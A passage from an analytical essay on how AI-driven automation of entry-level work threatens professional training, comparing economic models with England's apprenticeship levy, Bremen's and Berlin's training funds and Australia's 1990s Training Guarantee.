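With an expert who produces $200,000 a year and a discount rate of 10%, the most profitable training lasts ten years and the trainee begins at about $74,000. If a novice must produce $50,000 to beat the AI, the ratio of expert to novice output is 4, and AI changes nothing because trainees already begin above that level. If the AI improves until a novice must produce $100,000 to beat it, the ratio drops to 2. The senior must then immediately teach the trainee enough to produce $100,000, for nothing in return, and training shrinks to about seven years. The senior still does fairly well, receiving work worth $693,000 instead of $736,000.

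The loss grows quickly after that. At a threshold of $180,000, training lasts about a year and brings in only $190,000, so if recruiting and settling in a trainee costs $200,000, the firm trains nobody. But if AI raised the expert's output to $300,000 while the threshold stayed at $100,000, the ratio of output to threshold would be 3 and the bargain would be safe.

If the ratio is below *e*, the guarantee doesn't hold, but training hasn't necessarily collapsed, as the example shows. A high ratio also doesn't guarantee that trainees learn to check AI, because it measures only what people produce.

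### When juniors cannot live on low pay

Garicano and Rayo assume that trainees have no money. *The Broken Job Ladder* (Zhang 2026) examines how much that assumption matters. In Zhang's model, either juniors or AI can do a firm's routine work, and people become seniors only by doing such work under supervision. Before AI, firms needed juniors anyway, so training was free. Once AI does the work for less, training a junior costs the difference between the junior's pay and the price of the AI, which someone has to cover.

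If pay can fall freely, juniors pay for their training through lower wages, as in Becker's theory, and the career ladder largely survives. A drop in training also corrects itself, because seniors become scarcer and better paid, and the next graduates will then accept a lower starting wage to become seniors. Even a manager who ignores the future does little damage, because juniors do consider it and will take less pay in exchange for training.

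Juniors can help pay for their training by accepting lower wages, but living costs and minimum-wage laws limit how low their pay can go. Suppose AI can do a junior's work for $2,000, and the firm expects to gain $24,000 from having trained the junior. If the junior accepts $15,000 for the sake of their later career, the firm pays $13,000 more than it would for the AI, which is less than it gains, so it hires the junior. But if the junior needs $30,000 to live on, the extra cost is $28,000, and the firm uses the AI instead. The training is worth as much as before, and the junior would still take the job for $15,000 if they could live on that.

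In the US payroll data, employers hired fewer young recruits but left base pay alone, as one would expect if many had hit such a floor. This is weak evidence, because employers are often slow to cut pay for other reasons.

Once the firm has to bear the cost of training, it has less reason to train juniors whom rivals may poach, and a manager who expects to move on soon gives little weight to the return. Zhang finds that the number of seniors then falls below the efficient level, though not to zero, and that the economy can end up worse off than if AI had never arrived. But the efficient response to AI in the model is still to train fewer people than before, so a government that tried to restore the junior intake of 2022 would overshoot.

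Short-sighted managers can also erode the skill of people they already employ. In Caosun and Aral's model (*The Augmentation Trap*, 2026), an analyst who uses AI for half of the work drifts towards half of their potential skill. Even a manager who foresees this loss may accept it if the early gains are large enough, and a manager with a shorter horizon accepts more of it. Caosun and Aral assume this rate of decay, and the trials with endoscopists and patent lawyers suggest that real skill doesn't fade so predictably. But their model shows that hiring a junior may not be enough, because the manager still decides how much of the work the junior does unaided.

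#### What Zhang's model implies for policy

Credit is the cheapest remedy in Zhang's model because it deals directly with the obstacle. In the example, a loan of 15 towards living costs would let the junior accept a wage of 15, and the firm would then provide training without a subsidy. Private lenders won't offer such loans because they can't repossess a skill if the borrower stops paying, so a government would probably have to provide or guarantee them.

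If nobody will lend, a subsidy of slightly more than 4 closes the gap between the firm's extra cost of 28 and its gain of 24. If the government pays during training, this works whatever the manager's horizon. If it pays only when the junior qualifies, a manager who values a future dollar at 50 cents needs more than 8, and one who values it at 10 cents needs more than 40. The required payment grows without limit as the horizon shortens. Zhang writes more broadly in the abstract that "standard firm-side corrections fail under myopia", but by the paper's own reasoning, this applies only to late payments.

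The drawback of paying early is that the government cannot yet see whether the junior has learned anything. Zhang argues that a subsidy has to depend on verified training, because paying firms just to hire does not ensure that they train anyone. A firm could collect the money and have the junior forward AI drafts to clients all day. But checking the quality of supervision costs money and is much harder than counting people on a payroll.

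Zhang's own proposal is a residency run by a university. The university would enrol graduates, supervise them as they did routine work for sponsoring firms, and charge the firms for the finished work and the graduates for tuition. Tuition is not a wage, so wage floors would not apply to it, and graduates could pay it with student loans. Accreditation and records of the supervised work would certify that the training took place. A short-sighted firm could take part because it would pay only for work it needs now.

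Much of a residency's advantage over a low-paid job at a firm comes from access to student loans. In the running example, the firm would pay no more than 2 for work that AI can do for 2. If supervision costs 10, the graduate owes tuition of 8 and still needs 30 to live on. A residency without loans for living costs would therefore exclude the same people as the low-paid job. With such loans, graduates would borrow heavily for a career whose value depends on what AI can do in ten years. Catalini and colleagues are more hopeful that AI will make practice cheaper through personalized simulations, which would reduce how much graduates have to borrow.

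### Costs that individual firms ignore

Junior hiring could hold steady while the quality of training falls. In Ide's model, people work for one period as novices and then become experts with the same skill as the person they worked for. The best experts teach several novices at once, so good practice spreads from one generation to the next. When AI takes over more entry-level tasks, these experts need fewer novices. The novices they no longer hire all find jobs with less skilled experts, so they end up less skilled themselves.

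Output rises at first because the machines are more productive, but then grows more slowly permanently. In one of Ide's illustrations, each expert's team shrinks from 1.7 novices to 1.2. Output jumps by 68%, but after three periods, or about 30 years if each lasts ten years, it falls below what it would have been without the extra automation. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. A 2025 version of the paper roughly estimated that the United States would lose 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points of annual growth, depending on how much entry-level work AI takes over. Over 30 years, that would reduce output by roughly 1.5% to 10%, before counting the initial gain. The abstract of the June 2026 version omits the estimate.

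Here too, junior pay can't fall below a floor, which is zero. Novices would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no money and can't borrow. The experts therefore ignore part of what a training place is worth and automate too much. Ide thinks this also helps explain why places at top firms are so scarce (McKinsey accepts 0.6% of applicants), though such firms have other reasons to be selective.

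The effect on growth depends on what limits the best experts. If AI saves them enough supervision time to run more projects, they may take on more novices in total, and growth speeds up. If their own attention is the limit, growth slows. Ide considers the early evidence more consistent with a slowdown, but says nobody has yet tracked where displaced juniors go. There are only anecdotal reports of graduates moving to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

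#### The learning externality

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (2026), a University of Chicago working paper by Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, describes a problem that would remain even if juniors had plenty of money. In its model, people learn by doing tasks, and their skills are useful across a whole industry. The more tasks the industry leaves to people, the faster they all learn, but one firm is too small to affect that rate and so ignores it. A junior who offers to work for less can't change it either, because too many people would have to act together.

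Industries where people learn a lot on the job can end up with either of two outcomes at the same price of AI. In one, junior pay is low, so firms automate little, and juniors learn quickly and become skilled managers. Those managers develop new products and services, which create more tasks for the next juniors. In the other, junior pay is higher, firms automate most of the work, and few people learn enough to create anything new. Cheaper AI improves the first outcome and pushes the second towards a state in which nobody learns on the job. Profits are about the same in both, so firms have little reason to move from the second to the first, and workers bear nearly all of the loss from staying in the second.

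Afrouzi and colleagues recommend a tax on the profits from automating existing tasks and a subsidy, at the same rate, for spending on new ones. A tax on all AI could backfire because managers also use AI to create the tasks that juniors learn from. In industries where people learn less on the job, the model has only one outcome and no trap.

### Comparing loans, subsidies and taxes

Which remedy works depends on why the training isn't happening.

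| Remedy | Obstacle it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to trainees | Juniors can't live on trainee pay (Zhang) | Trainees carry the risk that AI makes the career worthless |
| Subsidies for training posts | Firms lose trainees to rivals, or managers are short-sighted (Zhang) | Firms may hire juniors without teaching them |
| Tax on automating junior tasks, with a subsidy for new ones | Nobody takes the industry's rate of learning into account (Afrouzi and colleagues) | The same AI tool often serves both uses |

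Loans work if the junior sees the value of training and lacks only the cash. They would also help in Garicano and Rayo's model, where training depends only on what the senior and the trainee can gain from it. In Kellogg Insight, Rayo suggests letting trainees repay the firm by working for lower pay for an extended period after training, which would serve as a loan. But courts would have to enforce the agreement, and the model's premise is that trainees can't make such promises. Loans would not solve the problem that Afrouzi and colleagues describe, because borrowers pay only for their own training and not for the benefit everyone else gets from an industry in which people learn quickly.

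A subsidy puts less risk on the trainee and more on the taxpayer. It can also offset a firm's losses from poaching. But in Zhang's example, subsidizing a firm whose junior could live on 15 would pay for training that would happen anyway, and the government can't easily tell that firm from one whose junior needs 30.

A tax on AI can give the firm the same incentive to train as a subsidy. If a tax of slightly more than 4 raised the price of the AI's work from 2 to just over 6, a junior paid 30 would cost less than 24 more than the AI, and the firm would train the junior. Unlike a subsidy, the tax raises money for the government. But it would also triple the price of routine work that nobody learns from, unless the government could identify the tasks that train people and tax only those. Such tasks differ between occupations and change as AI improves.

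The best-known recent argument for taxing automation is about lost consumer spending, not training. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that firms automate too much because displaced workers spend less and each firm bears only part of the lost sales. If a worker earns 100, spends half of it on the industry's products and replaces 30% of the lost wage with other income, automating that job costs the industry 35 in sales. In an industry of ten equal firms, the firm that automates bears only 3.5 of that, so they would tax each automated job at 31.5 to make the firm bear the full loss. A monopolist would pay no tax because it already bears the full loss. The rate therefore depends on how many competitors a firm has and how much its workers spend, but not on how much juniors learn from the work being automated.

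One of Zhang's predictions could help a government choose between these remedies. If the main obstacle is money, junior hiring should fall most where graduates have the least wealth and access to credit. Loans would then be the natural place to start. If firms are turning away well-off graduates just as often, money is not the main obstacle, and more lending would not persuade those firms to train them.

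## England's apprenticeship levy

Since April 2017, UK employers with an annual pay bill above £3 million have had to pay an apprenticeship levy of 0.5% of the amount above that threshold, whether or not they train any apprentices. In England, they get the money back as credit for training and assessing apprentices, who can be new recruits or existing employees. The government is now broadening the scheme into a Growth and Skills Levy, which also covers short courses, including some on AI.

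An employer with a pay bill of £10 million pays 0.5% of the £7 million above the £3 million threshold, or £35,000 a year. If all its staff live in England, it receives £35,000 of credit in an online account, which it can spend only on approved training. Until July 2026, the government added 10%, for a total of £38,500, and unused credit expired after 24 months.

The account doesn't hold the employer's own money. The Treasury sets the apprenticeship budget separately, and training providers draw their fees from that budget, according to the government's guide for employers, *The Growth and Skills Levy*. Most levy payers leave some credit unused, so the budget can also cover most or all of the training costs of smaller employers, who pay no levy. In 2023/24, 69.7% of the £2.5 billion budget went to levy payers' apprentices and 27.5% to other employers' apprentices. Only about 2% of employers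 pay the levy, according to the *Alan Milburn Review* (2026) by the University Vocational Awards Council (UVAC), which represents universities that offer apprenticeships.

### What the levy rewards

A firm that recruited only people trained elsewhere used to pay nothing towards training. Such a firm now pays a levy of £35,000 a year if its pay bill is £10 million, and it can benefit from that money only by training someone. This reduces free-riding, but by less than it might seem.

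The firm in the earlier example spends 100 on training someone and keeps 60 of the benefit. If the whole 100 were course fees, the firm could pay them with credit that would otherwise expire, and it would gain 60 from training instead of losing 40. But the credit covers only training and assessment, not wages. If fees are 30 and the other 70 goes on supervision and on wages above the value of the trainee's work, the firm still spends 70 of its own money to gain 60, so it trains nobody.

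The levy also takes no account of occupation. A law firm that hires all its solicitors from other firms pays the same rate as one that trains its own. When the first firm's levy credit expires, the money freed in the national budget may fund a hairdressing apprenticeship. That may be a good use of the money, but it does not add to the shared pool of legal expertise that the firm draws on.

Employers also have a reason to spend their credit on existing staff. Suppose a firm has £12,000 of credit about to expire. If it enrols one of its managers on a course, it gives up only the hours the manager spends away from normal work. If it instead hires a school leaver for £22,000 a year and enrols them, it also has to pay the salary and find someone to supervise them. The credit is worth the same either way, so training the manager is much cheaper unless the firm wanted a school leaver anyway.

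### What happened after 2017

Patrignani, Conlon and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of the Apprenticeship Levy on Apprenticeships and other training outcomes*, linked records of apprentices to the official register of businesses and compared the academic year 2015/16, before the levy, with 2018/19. For each enterprise, they divided the number of people starting apprenticeships by the number of employees. From the change at levy-paying enterprises they subtracted the change at similar enterprises that paid no levy, to remove trends that affected both.

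The closest comparison is between about 3,360 enterprises not far above the threshold, with pay bills of £3 million to £8 million, and 55,200 similar enterprises that paid no levy. English apprenticeships run from level 2, for entry-level jobs, to level 7, which is equivalent to a master's degree. Relative to the others, the levy payers started about 0.2 more apprentices per 100 employees at each of levels 2 and 3, and 0.1 more at level 4 and above, which roughly doubled their original number at those higher levels. There was no sign that employers cut other training to make room for apprenticeships.

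At level 2, a positive effect mostly meant a smaller decline. Across England, apprenticeship starts fell from around 500,000 a year before the levy to 390,000 in 2018/19. The share at level 2 fell from as much as 60% to 37%, while the share at level 4 and above rose from 4% to 19%. Employers paid almost £2.4 billion into the levy in 2018/19 and spent £716 million from their accounts, though they still had time to spend some of the rest.

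#### Why the levy's own effect is hard to isolate

In the same period, the government also replaced the old apprenticeship frameworks with a standard for each occupation and an external assessment at the end. It set a minimum length of 12 months, required apprentices to spend at least 20% of their time in off-the-job training, and changed what smaller employers paid. Longer apprenticeships with more off-the-job training could have reduced level 2 starts even without the levy.

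Comparing levy payers with other employers removes the effect of these reforms only if the reforms affected both groups equally. That is doubtful, because smaller employers depended on what was left in the budget, and some could not get funding for the apprentices they wanted. Among medium-sized enterprises, the share taking on apprentices rose from 48% to 55% for levy payers and fell from 36% to 25% for the rest. The gap grew by 18 percentage points, 11 of which came from the fall among employers who paid no levy. If the new funding system caused that fall, the comparison counts harm to those employers as a benefit of the levy.

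Patrignani and colleagues also counted an enterprise as a levy payer if it had taken on a levy-funded apprentice, among other signs. Some enterprises are therefore in the levy group because they trained someone, which would make the levy look more effective than it was.

A second test in the same study gives the levy less support. Employers who already trained many apprentices could use the credit for training they would have done anyway, so the levy should have had the most effect on those who had trained few. Employers who had trained few did improve relative to those who had trained many, but the same happened, to at least the same extent, among enterprises that paid no levy. Patrignani and colleagues interpret this as levy money softening the decline among the employers who had trained the most. They call their evidence as a whole "strongly suggestive" of more apprenticeship starts, but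 it is more convincing for the shift to higher-level apprenticeships than for an increase in the total number of starts.

Apprenticeship starts among 16-to-24-year-olds have fallen by around 40% in a decade, according to Camden's *Milburn sets out apprenticeship shake-up to favour young people* (2026). Learning and Work Institute's *Responding to the Milburn Review* (2026) puts the fall in youth apprenticeships at a third. Neither figure separates the effect of the levy from that of the pandemic or the other reforms, but a levy that makes it cheap to train existing staff would be expected to contribute to the fall.

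### How much of the training would have happened anyway

A subsidy can pay for a great deal of training and still add very little. If each place costs c and a share d of the places would have existed without the subsidy, the cost of each additional place is

c ÷ (1 − d)

At £12,000 a place, an additional place costs £24,000 if half of the training is deadweight and £120,000 if nine-tenths of it is.

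Half is a realistic figure. In the late 2000s, the government subsidized workplace training through a scheme called Train to Gain, but dropped it in 2010 after the National Audit Office found that half of the employers would have paid for the training themselves. Stein's *IFS calls for uniform subsidy rate for apprenticeship levy* recounts this history and cites Imran Tahir, an economist at the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research organization. Before Labour took office, Tahir argued that its plan to let employers spend levy money on other kinds of training risked "significant deadweight costs" of the same sort.

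Tahir also thought the existing subsidies were too generous. With the government's top-up, levy payers could get 110% of what they had paid in, and other employers had 95% of their costs covered. At those rates, an employer may choose an apprenticeship because it is almost free, even if a different course would suit the job better. Tahir proposed a lower, uniform rate, which the government could later raise for young people or particular industries. Employers who pay part of the fee are less likely to buy training they don't value, but they may also drop the training that most needs a subsidy because it mostly benefits their competitors.

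Deadweight in the levy is hard to measure because employers can relabel training they already provide. Suppose an accountancy firm has always hired 20 graduates a year and paid for their professional exams. It can enrol these graduates as apprentices and pay for the tuition with levy credit. Official statistics then show 20 new apprentices, even though they learn nothing they wouldn't have learned anyway. Patrignani and colleagues found that other training didn't fall, but this doesn't rule out relabelling, because their records cover only publicly funded courses and would miss tuition that firms used to buy privately.

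AI could make the levy useful even where it has paid for training that firms would have provided anyway, because firms may need the money once trainees' work no longer covers the cost of training them. So evidence that accountancy firms relabelled their trainees as apprentices in the past would not prove that they will keep hiring as many.

### Solicitors and accountants

Level 7 apprenticeships are the part of the scheme closest to the work that AI is taking over. They include a management course for senior leaders and the training of solicitors and accountants, whose first years of work consist largely of reading, summarizing and reconciling documents. The people who take them differ greatly in age, according to 2023/24 figures from Skills England, the government body that advises on training (*Evidence on defunding of level 7 apprenticeships*, 2026).

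| Level 7 apprenticeship | Starts | Under 19 | 19 to 24 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy or taxation professional | 9,210 | 320 | 6,270 | 2,620 |
| Senior leader | 7,140 | – | 70 | 7,070 |
| Solicitor | 1,350 | 140 | 610 | 600 |
| All level 7 | 23,870 | 470 | 8,000 | 15,400 |

Most of the accountants and solicitors were near the start of their careers (about 71% and 55% were under 25), while nearly all the senior leaders were established staff (1% were under 25).

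Since 1 January 2026, the government has funded new level 7 apprentices only if they are 21 or younger when they start. People who have been in care, or who have an education, health and care plan (which sets out support for special needs), are eligible up to the age of 24. Skills England's figures don't show how many of the 6,270 accountants aged 19 to 24 would have lost their funding under this rule. Many graduates are at least 22 when they start work, so the rule probably excludes many people in their first professional job.

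Skills England gave the government its advice in March 2025 and published it in April 2026, after the rule had taken effect. The agency found no economic reason strong enough to exempt any level 7 apprenticeship. People could train for law and accountancy before these apprenticeships existed, mostly through degrees funded by student loans, and still can. The qualifications are valuable to employers and trainees, so both have good reason to pay for them. Accountancy apprentices earn a median of £42,000 a year after finishing, compared with £31,000 across the UK.

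Employers told Skills England that without the subsidy they would train fewer people at level 7 or use shorter courses. Some law firms said they would recruit graduates instead, and finance employers said they might hire from abroad or move work there. These employers wanted to keep the subsidy, so they had reason to overstate the effects of losing it. Law firms also argued that the solicitor apprenticeship brings in people from a wider range of backgrounds. The figures for level 7 as a whole give that argument little support, since 12% of apprentices lived in the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with 17% of university students at the same level. But those apprentices include thousands of senior leaders, so the figure may not be representative of solicitor apprentices.

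The supply of people who can check AI depends on the total number of beginners who get supervised practice, so a law firm that replaces ten apprentices with ten graduates has not reduced it. Skills England is probably right that most firms would have made that switch in the past, when juniors' work helped to pay for them. Its argument is weaker if AI is also removing that income, because a firm that loses both the subsidy and the billable work may hire nobody. No published figures yet show whether firms are replacing apprentices with graduates or hiring neither.

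Age is also a crude test of who deserves support. The rule rightly ends funding for executives' management courses, but it also excludes a 23-year-old in a first audit job. Funding people of any age who are entering a profession for the first time would have distinguished between these cases better, though the government would have had to check applicants' work histories.

### The Growth and Skills Levy

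In August 2026 the government stopped adding 10% to employers' accounts and cut the life of new credit from 24 months to 12. It made these changes to bring account balances closer to the money in the budget, according to its notice to employers, *Changes to apprenticeship levy funding*. An employer with a £10 million pay bill could build up £77,000 of credit under the old rules, but can now build up only £35,000. A firm that trains at a steady rate loses only the top-up, but one that takes on a large group of trainees every few years can no longer save two years of credit for them.

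The government also changed what employers pay when their credit runs out. The employer's share for an apprentice aged 25 or over rose from 5% to 25%, which is an increase from £175 to £875 for a £3,500 customer service apprenticeship. The government pays the full cost for younger apprentices. This favours young people only at firms that have run out of credit, because the credit covers apprentices of any age equally.

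Employers can now also buy "apprenticeship units", courses of 30 to 140 hours for workers aged 19 and over. Three of the first ten are on AI leadership. One is about strategy, one about adopting, buying and governing AI, and one about reorganizing work around it. The other seven are in fields such as welding and battery manufacturing. According to North East Combined Authority's *Growth and Skills Levy Update*, employers can spend up to half their levy money on units.

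A manager who takes the governance unit might learn to arrange better checks on AI. But even 140 hours is less than four weeks of full-time work, and it can't replace the years a junior lawyer spends learning to recognize a bad lease. The units are also what Tahir warned about, short courses for existing staff that many employers would have bought anyway. Because credit expires sooner, employers have more reason to buy whatever they can arrange quickly.

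Other changes favour beginners. A government factsheet, *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026), lists 16 apprenticeships that lost funding for new starters in September 2026, including those for team leaders, operations managers and chartered managers. It says some apprenticeships mostly served as professional development for established employees aged 25 and over. From October, small employers that pay no levy can get £2,000 for recruiting an apprentice aged 16 to 24.

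### The Milburn review

Alan Milburn, a former cabinet minister, published a government-commissioned review of youth unemployment on 17 November 2026. Its goal is to cut the share of young people who are not in education, work or training from 13% to 5% by 2036. Milburn wants the Treasury to stop holding back part of the levy revenue, and wants employers to pay more towards training older apprentices. The government has not yet said which recommendations it will accept.

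Under Milburn's plan, employers would pay 25% of the training costs of apprentices aged 25 and over, rising to 50% by 2031–32, while the levy would cover the full cost for younger apprentices. Unlike the charge introduced in August, the new charge would apply even to employers with credit left. A firm with enough credit now pays nothing extra for a 30-year-old's £12,000 apprenticeship, but under the plan it would pay £3,000 in cash at first and £6,000 by 2031–32. Milburn has refused to exempt the National Health Service (Camden, 2026, *NHS must pay its share of over-25 apprenticeship costs, Milburn insists*). Ministers were already planning a similar 25% charge in October (Camden, 2026, *Employers face paying more for training older apprentices*).

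A source close to the government told Camden that the reasoning behind the charge was "nonsensical", because employers recruit for the jobs they need to fill and not by age. Mandy Crawford-Lee, the head of UVAC, argues similarly in *The Milburn review's proposals on apprenticeships miss the bigger economic picture* (2026) that charging more to train a 35-year-old nurse won't create a job for a 17-year-old. She welcomes the proposal on the Treasury's share, which she values at around £1 billion in 2027–28, but wants new money for young people instead of cuts to adult training. She also wants the government to publish evidence on the effects of the level 7 restriction before it goes any further. Her members would lose income from the charge, but her objection is still a good one, because the charge makes older staff more expensive to train without reducing the cost of employing a new junior.

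The charge might still help a little. Some firms with levy credit about to expire will look harder for a young recruit if they must add cash to spend the credit on a manager. The charge would also discourage employers from using the levy for management courses they would have bought anyway. But it would equally discourage them from training a 26-year-old career changer who might have gone on to spend 30 years as an auditor.

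*Government's unpicking apprenticeship deal with employers* (Crawford-Lee and Bourne, 2026) objects to the direction of all these reforms, arguing that the levy was a bargain in which employers would pay and in return would decide what training to buy. Bourne runs a training company. Employers know better than officials which skills they lack, but they also have reason to choose training whose benefits they can keep, such as a management course for someone who is unlikely to leave. A government that taxes employers because they ignore the benefits of training to everyone else can't expect them to consider those benefits when they spend the money.

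### Unaided skill and additional juniors

The external assessment at the end of an apprenticeship is the levy's best tool for testing how well people can check work, because someone other than the employer decides whether the apprentice can do the job. However, the assessment would show whether apprentices can find errors on their own only if they did part of it without AI. The government's guide does not make this a condition of funding.

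The current reforms make external testing less strict. Training providers will carry out parts of the assessment, and some of it can take place during the course. Independent organizations will still be responsible for ensuring the results are valid. This should reduce duplication and cost, but a provider has an interest in its own apprentices passing. The provider would also have to prevent apprentices from using AI during assessments, which Shen and Tamkin found hard even in a short experiment.

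Employers pay no national insurance, a payroll tax, on most of an under-25 apprentice's wages, and they receive £1,000 for each apprentice aged 16 to 18. The new £2,000 payment arrives in two parts, after 90 days and usually after a year. This avoids the weakness of late payments in Zhang's model, because the money comes early enough to influence a manager who expects to move on soon. But the largest law and accountancy firms can't claim the new payment because they pay the levy.

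Small payments to employers may not be enough in any case. In August 2025 the government launched foundation apprenticeships, entry-level jobs for young people for which employers can receive up to £2,000. The target is 30,000 starts by the end of this parliament. Official data cited by Gentle (2026), in *CIPD urges Milburn Review to back Apprenticeship Guarantee and flexible jobs*, showed 160 starts. The programme is still new, so this figure is better evidence of a slow start than of how employers will eventually respond.

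None of these payments depends on whether the firm hires more juniors than it otherwise would. The government could pay only for juniors above last year's intake, but that would exclude the firms where AI is reducing junior hiring the most. Suppose a firm plans to cut its intake from 20 to 12, and £12,000 a head would persuade it to hire 16 instead. Under that rule it would get nothing, because 16 is fewer than 20. If the government paid for all 16, it would spend £192,000 to save four jobs, or £48,000 for each.

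## Levies in Bremen, Australia and British construction

Under England's levy, an employer can spend its credit on a manager's course as easily as on a beginner's training. The German state of Bremen avoids this by paying employers a fixed sum for each apprentice. Australia's Training Guarantee of the 1990s, by contrast, let larger employers count almost any organized training toward their obligation. British construction has its own levy, which employers vote on and which is also charged on payments to subcontractors.

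### Bremen's payment for each apprentice

In 2024 Bremen had only 69 training places for every 100 young people who wanted one, according to Arbeitnehmerkammer Bremen's *KammerKompakt Ausbildung 2025*. The state's training fund began collecting money in 2025. It charges employers 0.27% of their gross wage bill and pays them €2,250 a year for each apprentice, according to *FAQs Ausbildungsfonds* (2025) from Handwerkskammer Bremen, the local chamber of skilled trades. The state can set this payment between €1,500 and €2,500, depending on how much money comes in (Bremer Senat, 2025). Small firms and firms that already pay into a similar fund are exempt, according to a presentation by WSI (2023), a research institute close to the unions.

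Each employer pays or receives only the difference between what it owes the fund and what the fund owes it. A firm with a wage bill of €4 million owes €10,800. If it has six apprentices, it is due €13,500 and so receives €2,700. If it has none, it pays the full €10,800.

An employer breaks even with one apprentice for every €833,000 in wages. That is one for every 17 employees if they earn €50,000 each, but one for every eight if they earn €100,000. A law firm therefore has to train more apprentices per employee than a supermarket does to break even.

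Either firm gains €2,250 a year by taking on one more apprentice. Apprentices at German firms with collective pay agreements earned an average of €1,209 a month in 2025 (Schönfeld and Wenzelmann, 2026, *Tarifliche Ausbildungsvergütungen 2025*). The payment covers about 16% of that wage and none of the cost of supervision, so it will probably persuade only firms that were already close to hiring. It also goes to firms that would have trained the same people anyway. If only one in 20 apprentices would not have been hired without the payment, each additional apprentice costs the fund €45,000 a year.

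The state government published the first results in Bremische Bürgerschaft's *Ausbildungsunterstützungsfonds* (2026). By December 2025, employers had reported wages that implied €31.7 million in levy, compared with a forecast of €38.6 million. They had also reported apprentices who qualified them for €27.2 million in payments. Many employers both owe the levy and qualify for payments, so the fund settles only the difference. By then it had demanded €12.0 million from net payers and paid out €5.2 million to net recipients.

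Employers had also filed 370 lawsuits against their bills and withdrawn 19. The other 351 involved only 7.4% of the employers with something to pay, but they delayed payment of €4.9 million, about 41% of the money demanded, because a disputed bill isn't due until the case ends. Five of the lawsuits came from companies in which Bremen has a stake. The state had to add €1 million from its budget to guarantee the payments to training firms, and no money was left for planned extras such as language support and exam preparation.

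By August 2026 about €4 million was available for these programmes, and the fund's board unanimously approved the first of them (bildungsklick's *Bremen*). A fund that pays out money as fast as it collects it needs a reserve from the start. The first-year accounts cover only money, not whether Bremen's firms took on more apprentices.

#### Berlin's levy on firms that train too few

Berlin passed a similar law in March 2026, but it pays only for additional apprentices (Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für Berlin, 2026). Employers with at least ten staff will pay into a fund if apprentices make up less than 4.6% of their workforce. The fund will refund an apprentice's full agreed pay if the employer has more apprentices than at the end of 2024 and apprentices exceed 3.1% of its staff.

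If a firm with 100 employees had three apprentices at the end of 2024 and took on two more, it would receive about €29,000 a year in Berlin at average rates of pay. Bremen would pay it €11,250 for all five, of which only €4,500 depends on hiring the extra two. Berlin's design therefore gives a much stronger incentive for the same money.

But the 2024 baseline, like paying English firms only for juniors above last year's intake, gives nothing to firms that have already cut back and then restore only some of the posts. These firms may not owe the levy either. A firm with 200 staff that has cut its apprentices from 20 to 12 is at 6%, still above 4.6%.

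The levy and the payments begin in 2028, and the labour ministry has not yet set the rate. The law lapses if Berlin's parliament finds that employers have created 2,000 additional apprenticeships since 2023 and maintained them for three consecutive years, which could happen before anyone pays. The law's future also depends on the next government, and the Left, the Greens and the SPD were still in coalition talks in early December 2026 (Rada (2026), in *Koalitionsverhandlungen in Berlin*).

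Berlin's employers have fought the law. Bitkom, the digital industry association, objects that firms must pay whether or not they can offer training places (*Berliner Abgeordnetenhaus verabschiedet Gesetz zur Ausbildungsförderung*, 2026). The chamber of commerce (IHK) points out that 40% of firms can't fill the places they have (*Verordnete Ausbildungsquoten sind keine Lösung*, 2026). For those firms the levy is simply a tax, unless they could attract applicants with better pay or conditions.

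In DEHOGA Berlin's *Gesetz zur Ausbildungsplatzabgabe ist Misstrauensvotum gegen die Berliner Wirtschaft* (2026), a joint statement by employers, the association for lawyers, doctors and other independent professions complains that the law disadvantages firms with up to 20 staff. A ten-person practice, for example, would need 0.46 of an apprentice to avoid the levy, and the law leaves an advisory board to suggest how to round such numbers. The association also complains that degree courses combined with work at a firm don't count as training. The second complaint matters more for checking AI, because many professionals learn their work through a degree and a first job, without an apprenticeship contract.

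### Australia's Training Guarantee

From 1990, Australian employers with a payroll above A$200,000 had to spend a minimum share of it on structured training or pay the shortfall to the tax office. *Mechanisms for increasing employer contributions to training* (Smith and Billett, 2004) gives the share as 1.5%. At that rate, a firm with a payroll of A$10 million had to spend A$150,000. If it spent only A$90,000, it owed A$60,000.

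According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Measuring Training in Australia* (2000), the training had to relate to employment, have defined aims and outcomes, and be developed or approved by someone with specified qualifications. Employers could count attendees' wages toward the requirement. A working year has about 250 days, so a firm could meet the requirement with less than four days of training per employee, even if it spent nothing on courses.

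These rules made it easy to reclassify existing activities as training. A firm that already held two days of product briefings a year could write down their aims, have a qualified person approve them, and count two days' wages for everyone who attended. That alone would come to 0.8% of payroll. Employers could also start counting costs they had ignored, such as trainers' salaries and travel.

Government surveys measured training in the third quarter of four different years:

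| | 1989 | 1990 | 1993 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers reporting training expenditure | 22% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Share of payroll spent on training | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Spending per employee | A$133 | A$163 | A$191 | A$186 |
| Training hours per employee | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Average spending was already above 1.5% before the scheme began, so the scheme probably required nothing new from many of the employers who trained most. Between 1989 and 1993, spending per employee rose by 44%, but hours of training rose by only 2%. Inflation accounts for some of the difference. The rest came from employers either paying more for about the same amount of training or counting more of its cost.

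Smith and Billett cite household surveys in which the share of workers who reported attending an in-house course fell from 35% in 1989 to 31% in 1993, while the share who reported being trained on the job rose from 72% to 82%.

Parliament suspended the charge from July 1994 and abolished the scheme two years later. In *Training down under*, published the month the charge was suspended, Baker (1994) judged that the levy had "not been very successful". Smith and Billett conclude more generally that untargeted national levies cause resentment and "superficial compliance". Employers were unhappy and training hours had hardly increased, so the government had little reason to defend the levy.

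Some researchers disagree, and blame the fall in spending after 1993 on the end of the scheme. Cully and Richardson, quoted by Smith and Billett, thought smaller employers had cut training, hoping to free-ride on others' training. But the Bureau of Statistics reports that firms gradually dismantled the records they had kept for the scheme, so part of the recorded fall may reflect less complete reporting. The share of workers who attended external courses rose from 12% in 1993 to 20% in 1997, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline in training.

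Even a real increase in spending might not have helped beginners much, because the rule counted a seminar for executives the same as a junior's first year. *Training reform back to square one*, an academic article, describes how modern personnel management cuts training that doesn't directly serve the firm's own needs.

### The British construction levy

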